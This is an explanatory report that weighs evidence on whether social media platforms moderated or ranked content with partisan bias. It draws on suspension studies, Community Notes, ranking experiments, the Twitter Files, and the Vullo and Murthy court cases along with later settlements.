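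Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump-hashtag users and 4.5% of the Biden-hashtag users, a ratio of 4.4. By the panel's ratings, however, the median Trump-hashtag user had also shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden-hashtag user. The Trump-hashtag accounts also looked more like bots, which Twitter had reason to remove whatever their politics.

The team then simulated a policy that suspended users without regard to their politics. Each link to a site that the panel distrusted carried a 1% chance of suspension, so a user who shared 10 such links had about a 10% chance of being suspended, and one who shared 40 had about a 33% chance. Under this policy, 2.41 times as many Trump-hashtag users as Biden-hashtag users would have been suspended. Using the fact-checkers' ratings instead of the panel's gave equivalent results.

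The simulated ratio of 2.41 depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of suspension per link, so its difference from the real ratio of 4.4 is not a reliable measure of Twitter's bias. At 0.1% per link, the users with 10 and 40 links would have chances of about 1% and 4%, a ratio of about 4. At 10% per link, their chances would be 65% and 99%, a ratio of only about 1.5. Twitter also suspended people for reasons that a count of news links doesn't capture. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, it removed more than 70,000 accounts that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory.

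The gap in suspensions alone does not show that Twitter was biased, because a fair policy would also have produced a large gap. Mosleh and his colleagues accept that their analysis does not rule out some bias. Techdirt goes further and says that sharing falsehoods predicted suspension better than political views did, but none of the passages it quotes from the study makes that comparison. Testing that claim would require comparing Trump and Biden supporters who had shared equally bad material.

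The team found similar differences in conduct beyond these 9,000 people, in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments that covered 16 countries from 2016 to 2023. Researchers cited the study in reply to the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into "tech censorship", according to Tech Policy Press' *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*. No number of complaints to that inquiry could show how often users on the other side did the same things and kept their accounts.

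### Who decides what is false

One objection is that people disagree about what counts as misinformation. If journalists and fact-checkers lean left, they may call a conservative site unreliable because they dislike its conclusions, and a platform that relies on their judgments will punish conservatives while appearing neutral.

*Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats this objection as serious and explains how the team tried to meet it. The panel of 970 ordinary people was balanced between Republicans and Democrats. When the team repeated the analysis with only the Republicans' ratings, Trump-hashtag users still shared far more links to low-quality sites.

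The panel gave relatively high ratings to the New York Post and the Daily Mail, which both lean right, as well as to The New York Times and The Washington Post. It gave its lowest ratings to sites such as Before It's News and Real News Right Now. This is good evidence that liberal fact-checkers did not invent the difference in conduct.

The panel's ratings don't settle whether Twitter's rules were fair. The panel rated whole sites, so sharing a true story from a disreputable site counted against a user, while sharing a false story from a respected site did not. Some panellists may also have marked a site down because they hadn't heard of it. Site ratings also can't reveal a bad decision about a single article, such as Twitter's blocking of a New York Post story on Hunter Biden's laptop in October 2020.

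Platforms also choose which falsehoods to write rules about, and a panel that rates news sites has no say in that choice. In 2020 Twitter had special rules on COVID-19 and election integrity. Reason notes that Trump supporters were more likely to share claims of a stolen election that year, whereas after 2016 Democrats were surely more likely to share dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat. The same rule on election claims might have had a different partisan effect four years earlier. A platform that adopts such a rule only when one side is making the claims may have a good reason, since those claims may be the dangerous ones at the time. But statistics on suspensions can't show whether it would have adopted the same rule if the other side had been making them.

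Studies of YouTube have a similar limitation. Shan Jiang, Ronald Robertson and Christo Wilson examined which comments disappeared from political videos and found heavier moderation under right-leaning ones. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) summarizes their work as finding that moderation was generally unbiased once they controlled for hate speech and extremeness. This is the right comparison for detecting unequal enforcement, but it can't test whether the definition of hate speech is itself slanted, because it takes that definition as given.

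### What X's own users flag

Another way to avoid relying on fact-checkers is to let users with opposing views judge individual posts. X (called Twitter until 2023) does this through Community Notes. Any contributor can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and others rate whether the note is helpful. X publishes the note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Joe Biden's account between January 2023 and June 2024, and only 13 met this standard.

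Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English-language notes from that period. They estimated each poster's party mainly from the accounts that poster followed.

| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that passed | 10.4% | 6.8% |
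| Notes that passed | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Contributors proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones, and those notes were about 1.5 times as likely to pass, so Republican posts received 2.3 times as many successful notes. The gap was widest on health, where Republicans wrote 82% of the posts with successful notes, and narrowest on the economy, where they wrote 64%.

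Renault and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. The first was that Republicans post more on X, but in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats had written more, even after Elon Musk bought the company. The second was that Democrats are overrepresented among the contributors and propose notes out of spite. If so, the requirement for agreement across viewpoints should have removed many notes on Republican posts and narrowed the gap among the notes that passed, but the gap was wider among those notes.

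The ratio of 2.3 is not adjusted for how many people saw each post. Widely read posts presumably attract more notes, and there is evidence that X's ranking software gave conservatives extra exposure in 2023. Greater exposure could explain part of the difference in proposed notes, but it explains the difference in success rates less easily, particularly since that difference persisted after adjusting for the poster's follower count and the topic.

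The result is stronger than the *Nature* study on who decides, because contributors judged specific claims without experts. Both sides also helped set the standard by which the study measures conduct. It is weaker on enforcement, because a note only adds context to a post and the study includes no suspensions to compare with that conduct. The result also undercuts Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's stated reason for replacing fact-checkers with notes, that fact-checkers were biased against Republicans, because a company that penalized posts based on Community Notes would still penalize Republicans more often.

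### Removals that users report

Other groups besides conservatives also say that moderators single them out. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 Americans whether, in the past year, a social media site had taken down their content or account "for reasons you disagreed with". They deliberately recruited many transgender people, members of racial minorities and conservatives, so the sample does not represent the country.

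About 34% of conservatives reported losing content, compared with 30% of liberals and 25% of moderates. The difference between transgender people (46%) and others (26%) was much larger. The odds of having a whole account removed were about four times as high for transgender people as for others, three times as high for conservatives as for moderates, and two and a half times as high for Black people as for white people.

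The conservative figure is low compared with the 4.4-to-1 ratio in the *Nature* study. The samples differ greatly, since people who tweet #Trump2020 are not typical conservatives. The outcomes also differ, and losing one post is much more common than losing an account. The 4.4-to-1 ratio is the most quoted number, but it describes unusually political users of one platform.

In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues asked people which of their posts had been removed. Conservatives mostly described offensive posts, misinformation, adult content and hate speech. Transgender people often described posts that a site had treated as adult although they seemed to follow its rules, and Black people described posts about racism or racial justice. The team concluded that moderators had mostly followed the rules when removing conservatives' posts, but had often removed the other groups' posts by mistake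 or in grey areas.

That conclusion depends on the team's judgements of posts it knew only from users' descriptions, and people who feel wronged may describe their posts too favourably. All four team members disclosed that they were politically liberal, and conservative readers might have put more of the conservatives' posts into the grey area. Nearly a quarter of the people who had lost content blamed a volunteer moderator, such as the administrator of a Facebook group, rather than the company. The survey can help identify groups that feel mistreated and places to look for errors, but it can't be used to measure how often a platform wrongly removed content.

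### Arabic, Hebrew and Palestinian content

The dispute over Palestinian content does not follow the usual American party lines. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to examine how it had moderated Facebook and Instagram during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, and gave it access to internal data. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

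The consultancy found no sign that Meta intended this, but the treatment was still unequal, because a violent post in Hebrew was more likely to stay up than an equally violent one in Arabic. Suppose 100 posts in each language break a rule, and software finds 60 of the Arabic posts while users report 20 of the Hebrew ones. Even if reviewers apply the rule perfectly to every post they receive, Arabic speakers lose three times as many posts. Someone who examined only the reviewers' decisions would find no bias.

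After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases in which Meta had removed or suppressed content. In all but one, the content peacefully supported Palestinians. Human Rights Watch had publicly asked for such cases, so this ratio doesn't measure Meta's behaviour, just as the 22 suspensions didn't measure Twitter's. The cases do show that Meta made many similar mistakes, and they are more informative alongside the earlier review, which had identified a mechanism that could cause such mistakes.

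In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) looked for "shadow bans", in which a platform quietly shows someone's posts to fewer people. Users can't easily prove that this is happening. In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts, which they had chosen in advance to represent opposing sides on Donald Trump, on Israel and the Palestinians, and on immigration enforcement.

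When Ibrahim and Girmay pooled the hourly readings, an ordinary statistical test seemed to prove that accounts on the two sides of the Israel debate differed in reach. The gap was modest, but the test gave a probability below one in 10¹⁴⁰ that it arose by chance. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts instead of hourly readings.

A video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as at two o'clock, so each hourly count adds little new information. Similarly, weighing 25 people every hour for a month produces a lot of numbers, but the data still cover only 25 people. When accounts were assigned to sides at random, so that no real difference could exist, the hourly test still found a difference 95% of the time. The test on accounts found one about 4% of the time, as it should.

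Other differences between the accounts had also distorted the results of the hourly test. The pro-Palestinian accounts had a median follower count 3.6 times as high and posted mostly in Arabic. TikTok shows many videos to people who don't follow the creator, so a large account tends to get fewer views per follower, which can look like suppression.

This is a valuable warning about how people measure bias, but the audit could detect only fairly large effects. It had 31 accounts on Trump, 25 on Israel, and too few on immigration to draw a conclusion. Suppose every account on one side were compared with every account on the other. The audit could rule out a gap so large that one side would reach more people, relative to its followers, in about three-quarters of those comparisons, but it could easily have missed a smaller penalty. The sample could not include accounts that TikTok had already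 banned, so the audit provides no evidence about removals.

### Which side the ranking software favours

A company could suspend more conservatives and still show conservative posts to more people, because the staff who enforce rules and the software that ranks posts do different jobs. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) studied the ranking in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. All of them had worked for Twitter, one as a paid consultant, and had data that no outsider could collect.

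When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed, which showed the newest posts first. Researchers compared these users with users on the ranked feed. If 10% of people on the chronological feed see a party's tweets and 15% on the ranked feed do, the amplification is 50%.

Between April and August 2020, the ranked feed amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of seven countries. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

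The team found no link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians one at a time. Results for parties and individuals can differ because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles each one's audience from 10 people to 20. If one party's politicians used to reach the same 10 people but now have no audience in common, the party's combined audience rises from 10 to 40. If the other party's politicians had separate audiences all along, its combined audience rises only from 20 to 40. Whether Twitter favoured the right therefore depends partly on whether we care about parties or individual politicians.

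The random assignment makes this the best evidence of what Twitter's ranking did before the company changed hands. But people on the chronological feed also saw posts that others had found through the ranked one, which probably made the measured differences too small. The experiment also doesn't show why the right gained. Software that promotes whatever people respond to will favour a party whose posts provoke more responses, whatever its designers think of that party. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, also based on Twitter before the sale, points in a similar direction. It reports that automated accounts that started by following left-leaning news sources drifted towards the centre, while those that started with right-leaning sources stayed where they were.

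Neither experiment measured moderation, so they don't refute conservatives' complaints about suspensions, but they are evidence against the broader claim that Twitter as a whole worked to hide conservative opinion.

### X since the sale

Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022. The ranking experiment, the bots and the suspensions in the *Nature* study all predate the purchase, as do most of the complaints conservatives still cite. Research on X since then has mainly been about what its software promotes.

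*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) compares the ranked feeds that 806 Americans shared with researchers in February 2023 with chronological feeds for the same people at the same moment. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning ones, whichever party the reader supported. Musk gained the most, appearing in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones in a politically balanced group of 376 readers.

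The advantage for right-leaning accounts disappeared when Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. They concluded that these accounts benefited because of how they behaved and who noticed them, not necessarily because of their politics. That is reasonable for agitating posts, which anyone can write, but less convincing for Musk's attention. If a platform's owner mostly replies to people he agrees with, and the software favors those people, they may still be benefiting from their politics through his attention.

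A few months later, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid nearly 5,000 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed. Some users also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
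| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Ranking helped conservative posts more than liberal ones, though these users still saw more liberal posts on both the ranked and chronological feeds. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made people somewhat more conservative in their policy priorities and more critical of the criminal investigations into Trump. Switching the other way had no such effect, perhaps because people kept following the activists they had already discovered.

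Gauthier and colleagues relied mostly on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and X could have changed its software during the experiment without telling anyone. Their results also date from 2023. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, and his colleague Mark Andrejevic analyzed data from 2024. They found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump on July 13, and that right-leaning accounts gained visibility over progressive ones. But a gunman shot at Trump the same day. Interest in right-leaning accounts would have risen that week under almost any ranking system, so the timing alone doesn't show that X changed its software.

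None of this research compares how often X has suspended conservatives and liberals for similar conduct since 2022. The evidence on visibility suggests that the right has gained from the platform's ranking, both before and after the sale, but this doesn't show that X now enforces its rules against the left.

### How a neutral rule can silence a minority

Moderation might also affect people whose posts stay up. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Spiral of Silence*, built a mathematical model in which a platform deletes toxic posts from both sides and keeps all civil ones. Readers in the model dislike toxic posts and also civil posts from the other side. Once the toxic posts are gone, more people see the civil ones.

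As a simplified example, suppose 70% of readers belong to the majority side and 30% to the minority. A writer gains 1 point for each reader on their own side, who is likely to be friendly, and loses half a point for each reader on the other side. The writer also gains 8 points from the pleasure of posting.

| | 100 readers (before moderation) | 200 readers (after moderation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
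| Majority writer | 70 − 15 + 8 = 63 | 140 − 30 + 8 = 118 |
| Minority writer | 30 − 35 + 8 = 3 | 60 − 70 + 8 = −2 |

Both writers post before moderation. Afterwards, the majority writer has more reason to post and the minority writer stops, even though the platform has never moderated a civil post. This effect occurs only when the audience is lopsided and the two sides are strongly hostile to each other. If the audience were evenly split, each writer would gain from the extra readers.

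Bao and Liu considered personalized feeds as a remedy. These protect minority writers from hostile readers, but they also shrink the audience and can bring toxic posts back within each side. The model doesn't specify which side is the minority on any real platform, and nobody has measured how large the effect is. If the effect exists, studies of suspensions or removals could not find it, because the missing posts were never written. A platform might reasonably accept this loss of posts to get rid of threats and abuse, but it could not claim that the policy affects both sides equally.

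### What outsiders can no longer measure

An ideal test of unequal enforcement would collect posts before moderators reached them, have people of different politics judge each one, and check later which the platform had removed. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) came close for hate speech. The study used a record of all 375 million public tweets from September 21, 2022, about five weeks before Twitter's sale, with each tweet captured ten minutes after it was posted. Trained native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages according to Twitter's policy. Five months later, the team checked which tweets were still online.

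In one study of Twitter, about 80% of hateful tweets were still online when researchers checked. Twitter was hardly more likely to remove hate speech than ordinary tweets, although scams and adult content disappeared far more often. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful tweets, and the researchers detected no difference between languages. Users had probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves, since Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of those who posted hate speech.

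The low rate of punishment leaves room for unequal treatment of the parties. A platform that punishes nearly every violator can do little to favour anyone, but if it punishes only one in ten, the outcome depends heavily on whom its software detects and whom other users report. Either could differ by party without any decision at the company. But if the platform missed violators at random, both sides would be affected alike, so the low rate alone is not evidence of unequal treatment.

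Tonneau and colleagues do not report how moderation compared between left and right. Someone could use their data to estimate each user's politics and check whether equally hateful tweets from each side were equally likely to be removed. That would directly test for unequal enforcement, but a comparison that judged tweets by Twitter's own policy could not detect a slant in the policy.

Repeating the exercise on X would be much harder because the company ended free access to its data in 2023. Renault and colleagues collected their sample of ordinary posts through a paid service that launched at $5,000 a month for about a million posts. At that rate, collecting as many tweets as were posted in a single day in September 2022 would take 31 years and cost nearly $1.9 million. X does publish the full record of Community Notes, which partly explains why researchers have studied them so closely.

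Other companies have become harder to study. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data, but mainly to study risks within the EU, so it offers little help with a dispute about American parties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

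Even with access to every public post, researchers would lack the most important facts. They can see that a post is gone, but usually not whether its author deleted it, which rule a moderator applied, or who had asked the company to review it.

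## What internal files and court cases show about government pressure

Internal emails and court records sometimes show who contacted a platform about a post and how its staff reacted. Most of those now public came from a new owner, a whistleblower, a congressional committee or a plaintiff, who each had reasons for choosing them.

### The laptop story

On October 14, 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, had left at a Delaware repair shop. Donald Trump's lawyer, Rudy Giuliani, had given the paper a copy of the hard drive. Twitter blocked links to the story, even in private messages, and told the Post to delete its own tweets about it. Facebook let people share the story but showed it to fewer users.

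Twitter was applying a rule against distributing hacked material. Yoel Roth, its former head of trust and safety, told Congress that the activity around the laptop had looked to his team like Russia's 2016 hack and leak of documents (Roth, 2023, *Statement of Yoel Roth, PhD*). He had advised Twitter to stop recommending the articles while it learned more. The rule had no such milder option, so the company blocked them.

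Twitter admitted its error within about a day and changed the rule. The Post's account stayed frozen for two weeks, until Twitter made an exception for it, according to JURIST's *Former Twitter employees deny government involvement in decision to block Hunter Biden* (2023). The revised rule would have let the paper post the material again, but the paper did not do so. Roth and three other former employees testified that the government had played no part in the decision to block the material.

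The FBI's role was more ambiguous than either side usually admits. It had held Hunter Biden's laptop since December 2019. Before the 2020 election it warned platforms about a possible Russian leak, and when Facebook asked about the laptop on the day the story broke, an FBI official declined to comment. That may have been routine, since the FBI often refuses to discuss its investigations. But an agency can influence a company without threatening it if it raises a suspicion and then withholds information that would dispel it.

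The decision hurt one candidate, but showing that Twitter was politically selective would require a similar case that it treated differently. Conservatives pointed to The New York Times' report on Trump's tax records a few weeks earlier, which Twitter had not restricted. The Times described the records without publishing them, while the Post published images of the emails, so Twitter had a reason to treat the two stories differently. The comparison is imperfect, and a single pair of cases can't show whether that was the real reason.

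### The Twitter Files

In December 2022, soon after buying Twitter, Elon Musk gave a small group of journalists access to its internal messages. Their reports became known as the Twitter Files. Musk required them to publish the documents on Twitter first, according to The Nation's *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Twitter Files?*. He chose the journalists, and outsiders could not search the archive to see what they had left out.

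Some of the disclosures were important. Twitter had told the public that it did not "shadow ban" people, but the files showed that staff had quietly limited the reach of certain accounts. One belonged to Jay Bhattacharya, a Stanford professor who opposed COVID-19 lockdowns. (Twitter used a narrow definition of shadow banning that covered only posts nobody else could see.)

The files also showed that both parties could ask Twitter's staff to review posts. Matt Taibbi, one of the journalists, argued that the system still favoured the left because most of the staff were liberal and Democrats had more ways to complain. ProMarket's *What's in the Twitter Files* (2023) repeats the files' figure that 99% of employees' political donations in 2022 went to Democrats. That is good evidence of what the employees believed, but not of how they decided cases.

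Roth replied that the employees who answered emails from campaigns had no power to enforce the rules. This separation would reduce the risk of favouritism but not remove it, because a campaign's complaint may still reach the right person faster than an ordinary user's.

As with the gap in suspensions, one party may have had more successful requests because it asked more often or because staff favoured it. To tell which, we would need to know how many requests each party made and how many Twitter refused. We would learn little about typical enforcement even from a complete archive of requests, because most moderation involves users no politician has mentioned.

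Musk claimed that the Twitter Files showed the government violating the First Amendment. In June 2023, his own company's lawyers denied this in court (CNN, 2023). They had an interest in denying it because they were defending Twitter against a lawsuit by Trump, but lawyers can face penalties for misleading a judge. They wrote that the messages contained no specific government demand to remove content, let alone one backed by a threat. Musk had cited a list of tweets that Biden's campaign asked Twitter to review, but Biden was not in office at the time, and some of the tweets contained nude images posted without consent. Trump's administration had also sent requests.

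Roth gave more detail about the FBI in the Knight Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight* (2023). He had exchanged more than 150 emails with the bureau in nearly three years. A typical message listed accounts that might break Twitter's rules and left any action to the company. Platforms acted on about half of the FBI's reports. That rate shows they could refuse, but to tell whether the FBI's name made them more compliant, we would also need to know how often they acted on equally good reports from people outside law enforcement.

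Roth also disputed the claim that the FBI had caused platforms to ban hacked material. Facebook had a rule against it by April 2018, before the first organized meeting between the platforms and law enforcement that May. Twitter introduced its rule in October. Roth is defending his own work, but others can check the dates.

### Facebook's protected users

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal used internal files from the whistleblower Frances Haugen to describe a different kind of unequal treatment at Facebook, a programme called XCheck, or "cross-check". It began as a second review to prevent embarrassing mistakes with famous accounts. By 2020 it covered at least 5.8 million users. Some were exempt from enforcement altogether, while others could keep a post up until a more senior reviewer checked it, and that check often did not happen.

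The protected users included Trump and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, so the list did not obviously favour one party. But it gave incumbents an advantage, particularly in state and local races, because it included most government officials and not all of their challengers. Facebook staff had concluded in 2019 that the company was not doing what it publicly said it did.

Meta's Oversight Board criticized the XCheck programme in December 2022 for serving the company's business interests more than its human rights commitments. Protected posts stayed up for more than five days on average while reviewers decided whether to remove them. The XCheck files are stronger evidence about routine practice than emails about famous cases, because they describe a standing system and its size. But they don't show how often similar posts by politicians of each party stayed up.

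Twitter was lenient towards Trump too. According to *‘Hindsight is 20/20’* (Amiri, 2023), Anika Collier Navaroli, who worked on Twitter's moderation policies, told the congressional committee investigating the January 6 attack that executives tolerated his rule-breaking because they enjoyed being his favourite platform. In 2023 she also testified that Trump's White House had asked Twitter to remove an insulting tweet about him by the model Chrissy Teigen, but Twitter left it up.

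### Pressure over COVID-19 posts

In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook in 2021 to remove some COVID-19 posts, including jokes. DW's *Zuckerberg* (2024) reports that he called the pressure wrong and regretted not objecting more openly. He also wrote that Meta had made the decisions itself. The White House replied that it had encouraged responsible behaviour during a deadly pandemic and left the choices to the companies.

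Zuckerberg wrote the letter while under pressure from Republicans. Jordan had threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress the year before, and Trump, who might soon be president again, had talked of imprisoning him. The letter is therefore weaker evidence than messages Facebook's staff sent one another in 2021, which they did not expect the public to read.

Jordan's committee obtained some of those messages. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran Facebook's global affairs, asked why the company had removed claims that the coronavirus was man-made. A colleague answered that the company had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more" and shouldn't have removed the claims. In another message, Clegg worried about fighting the White House when Facebook needed its help on matters such as data transfers from Europe.

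These emails are the best evidence that government pressure affected a platform's rules. Even Roth, who rejected most of the claims about the FBI, thought the Facebook documents showed the effects of coercion. But the timing is a problem, because Facebook announced the rule in early February 2021, before the White House contacts at issue in the later court case began. The colleague's phrase "and others" also allows for other causes.

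### Where persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment restricts the government but generally not private companies, so a platform may remove a lawful post. Officials may criticize the post and ask the platform to reconsider it, but they may not order the platform to remove it or otherwise use government power to force the decision.

The Supreme Court explained where this line lies in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, after a school shooting in Florida. She allegedly told them she would be less interested in unrelated violations at Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed and later cut its ties with the NRA.

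The justices unanimously held that these facts, if true, would violate the First Amendment. An offer of leniency can coerce a company as effectively as a threat of punishment. They asked whether a reasonable person would have understood Vullo's words as a threat, considering such factors as

- how much power the official had over the company,
- the wording and tone of the message,
- whether it mentioned bad consequences, and
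- how the company understood and reacted to it.

No single factor decides whether government pressure amounts to coercion. Vullo, a New York regulator, could criticize the NRA as harshly as she liked and punish genuine violations of insurance law, but she could not use her regulatory power to suppress the group's speech. Because the case was at an early stage, the Supreme Court assumed that the NRA's account was true. In 2025 a lower court held that Vullo was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

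### Why *Murthy* turned on standing

A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court decided the better-known dispute, originally filed as *Missouri v. Biden*. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had accused federal officials of pressing platforms to censor posts about COVID-19 and elections. A district judge sided with them and ordered many officials to stop. An appeals court narrowed the order but mostly agreed with the judge.

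In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed this ruling by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. The majority found that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning a large enough personal stake for a federal court to hear their request. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order limiting what officials could do in the future, they had to show that an official was likely to make a platform suppress their own speech soon.

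Past events could support such a prediction only if the details matched. Suppose an official complains to Facebook on March 1 about vaccine posts, and Facebook removes a nurse's vaccine post on March 10. The timing is some evidence that the complaint led to the removal. It is much weaker evidence if Facebook had already removed similar posts of hers in January, and no evidence if Twitter removed the post instead.

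Most of the plaintiffs' claims had mismatches of this kind. Martin Kulldorff, an epidemiologist, complained about restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn but relied on White House messages to Facebook. Jim Hoft, who owns the website Gateway Pundit, blamed a policy on hacked material for the removal of a post, but Twitter had removed it under its rule against sharing intimate images. The post also belonged to his brother. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best case, but Facebook had begun restricting her before nearly all of its contacts with the officials. By the time she sued in 2022, those contacts had also become much less frequent.

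The majority added that many of the district judge's findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For example, he wrote that Twitter had created a streamlined process for the White House's censorship requests, but the emails he cited were about an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

The majority in *Murthy* did not clear the officials, and accepted that they had played a role in at least some of the platforms' decisions. One White House official, angry that Facebook had left up a post, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another told the company that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it." Samuel Alito, who dissented with two other justices, thought that Hines had standing and that the officials had violated the Constitution.

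The decision also left people in her position with few remedies. They can't easily win an order against future pressure once the pressure has stopped, and the Supreme Court has never allowed people to sue federal officials for damages directly under the First Amendment. Jawboning usually happens in private, so a user may not learn about it until it is too late to ask for an order.

### Settlements with a friendly government

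The case returned to the district court, and in January 2025 Trump became president again. On his first day he issued an executive order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". This left his Justice Department defending officials whom the order had condemned. Two plaintiffs had to leave the case because they had joined the government. One was Bhattacharya, who now ran the National Institutes of Health, one of the defendants.

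The two sides signed a settlement on March 23, 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* contains these terms:

- It binds three agencies: the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
- It lasts ten years.
- It covers five platforms: Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.
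- It protects only the plaintiffs' own accounts, meaning those of three people and of Missouri and Louisiana officials and agencies acting officially.
- The agencies may not threaten a platform with punishment to make it suppress the plaintiffs' protected speech, or dictate its decisions. They may still give it information and call a post wrong.
- Neither side admits anything about the facts or the law, except where the text explicitly does so.

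The decree does not bind the White House or the FBI, although the White House sent some of the harshest messages in the case. It also doesn't protect other users, so if the CDC threatened Facebook over a post by a doctor in Ohio, she would have to bring her own lawsuit. To enforce the decree, a plaintiff must first give the agency 15 business days to correct the problem. After that, the judge can only order the agency to withdraw its statements and declare them void.

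The Missouri Attorney General claimed in *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* that the government had acknowledged in the consent decree that the Biden administration censored posts about COVID-19, the Hunter Biden laptop and the 2020 election. The passage in the decree only describes the plaintiffs' allegations. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that two of those three subjects came up before Biden took office. She has a stake in the dispute because Hines and Hoft sued her over her research on election rumours, but the text of the decree supports her on this point.

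In May 2026 the US government settled for $150,000 with Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter and critic of COVID-19 vaccines whom Twitter had banned in August 2021. *US Government Settles With Former NYT Reporter in Censorship Case* (Stieber, 2026) reports that the agreement stated the government "did in fact violate the First Amendment" by pressuring companies such as Twitter. Berenson said in The Free Press' *Two Drinks with Alex Berenson* that he would have refused the money without that admission.

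DiResta's *Settlements-as-Spin* (2026) notes that the agreement attributes this concession to Trump's own executive order. The agreement also includes a clause denying any admission of liability. Berenson thinks the concession will help his remaining lawsuit, in which he accuses Pfizer's chief executive and a board member of conspiring against him. The Federalist's *Covid Dissenter Alex Berenson's Free Speech Victory Might Be the First* (2026) quotes him calling it proof that the administration forced him off Twitter.

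An admission is usually strong evidence because it hurts the person who makes it. Here, the officials who admitted wrongdoing were accusing their political opponents, and taxpayers paid for the settlement. If a later Democratic administration settled with people who accuse Trump's officials of censorship, its admission would be equally weak evidence. The case against the previous administration has to rest on evidence from the time.

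That evidence is better in Berenson's case than anything in *Murthy*. White House officials named him at a meeting in April 2021 and asked why Twitter had not banned him. Twitter answered that he had not broken its rules. It did not ban him until late August, after a tweet that apparently counted as his fifth strike. The complaint closest to the ban came from Scott Gottlieb, a Pfizer board member who had run the Food and Drug Administration under Trump and no longer held office. The records show that officials directly pressured Twitter over one person's speech and that Twitter resisted. Nobody has established how much the earlier White House pressure contributed to the ban.

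### Pressure from the Trump administration

In September 2025 the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel said that Trump's supporters were trying to portray the man accused of killing the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as anything but one of them. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, condemned the remark on a podcast. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," he said. He added that companies could take action on Kimmel or the commission would have more work to do. Nexstar, which owned many ABC stations and needed the commission's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing the programme. ABC suspended it the same day and brought it back the following week.

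Carr denied threatening anyone, and stations are free to drop a host who offends their viewers. But his commission licenses stations and reviews their mergers, he referred to consequences, and the companies acted within hours. These facts are closer to those in *Vullo* than the FBI's messages to Twitter are. Republican senator Ted Cruz, who disliked Kimmel's remarks, compared Carr's words to a mafia threat.

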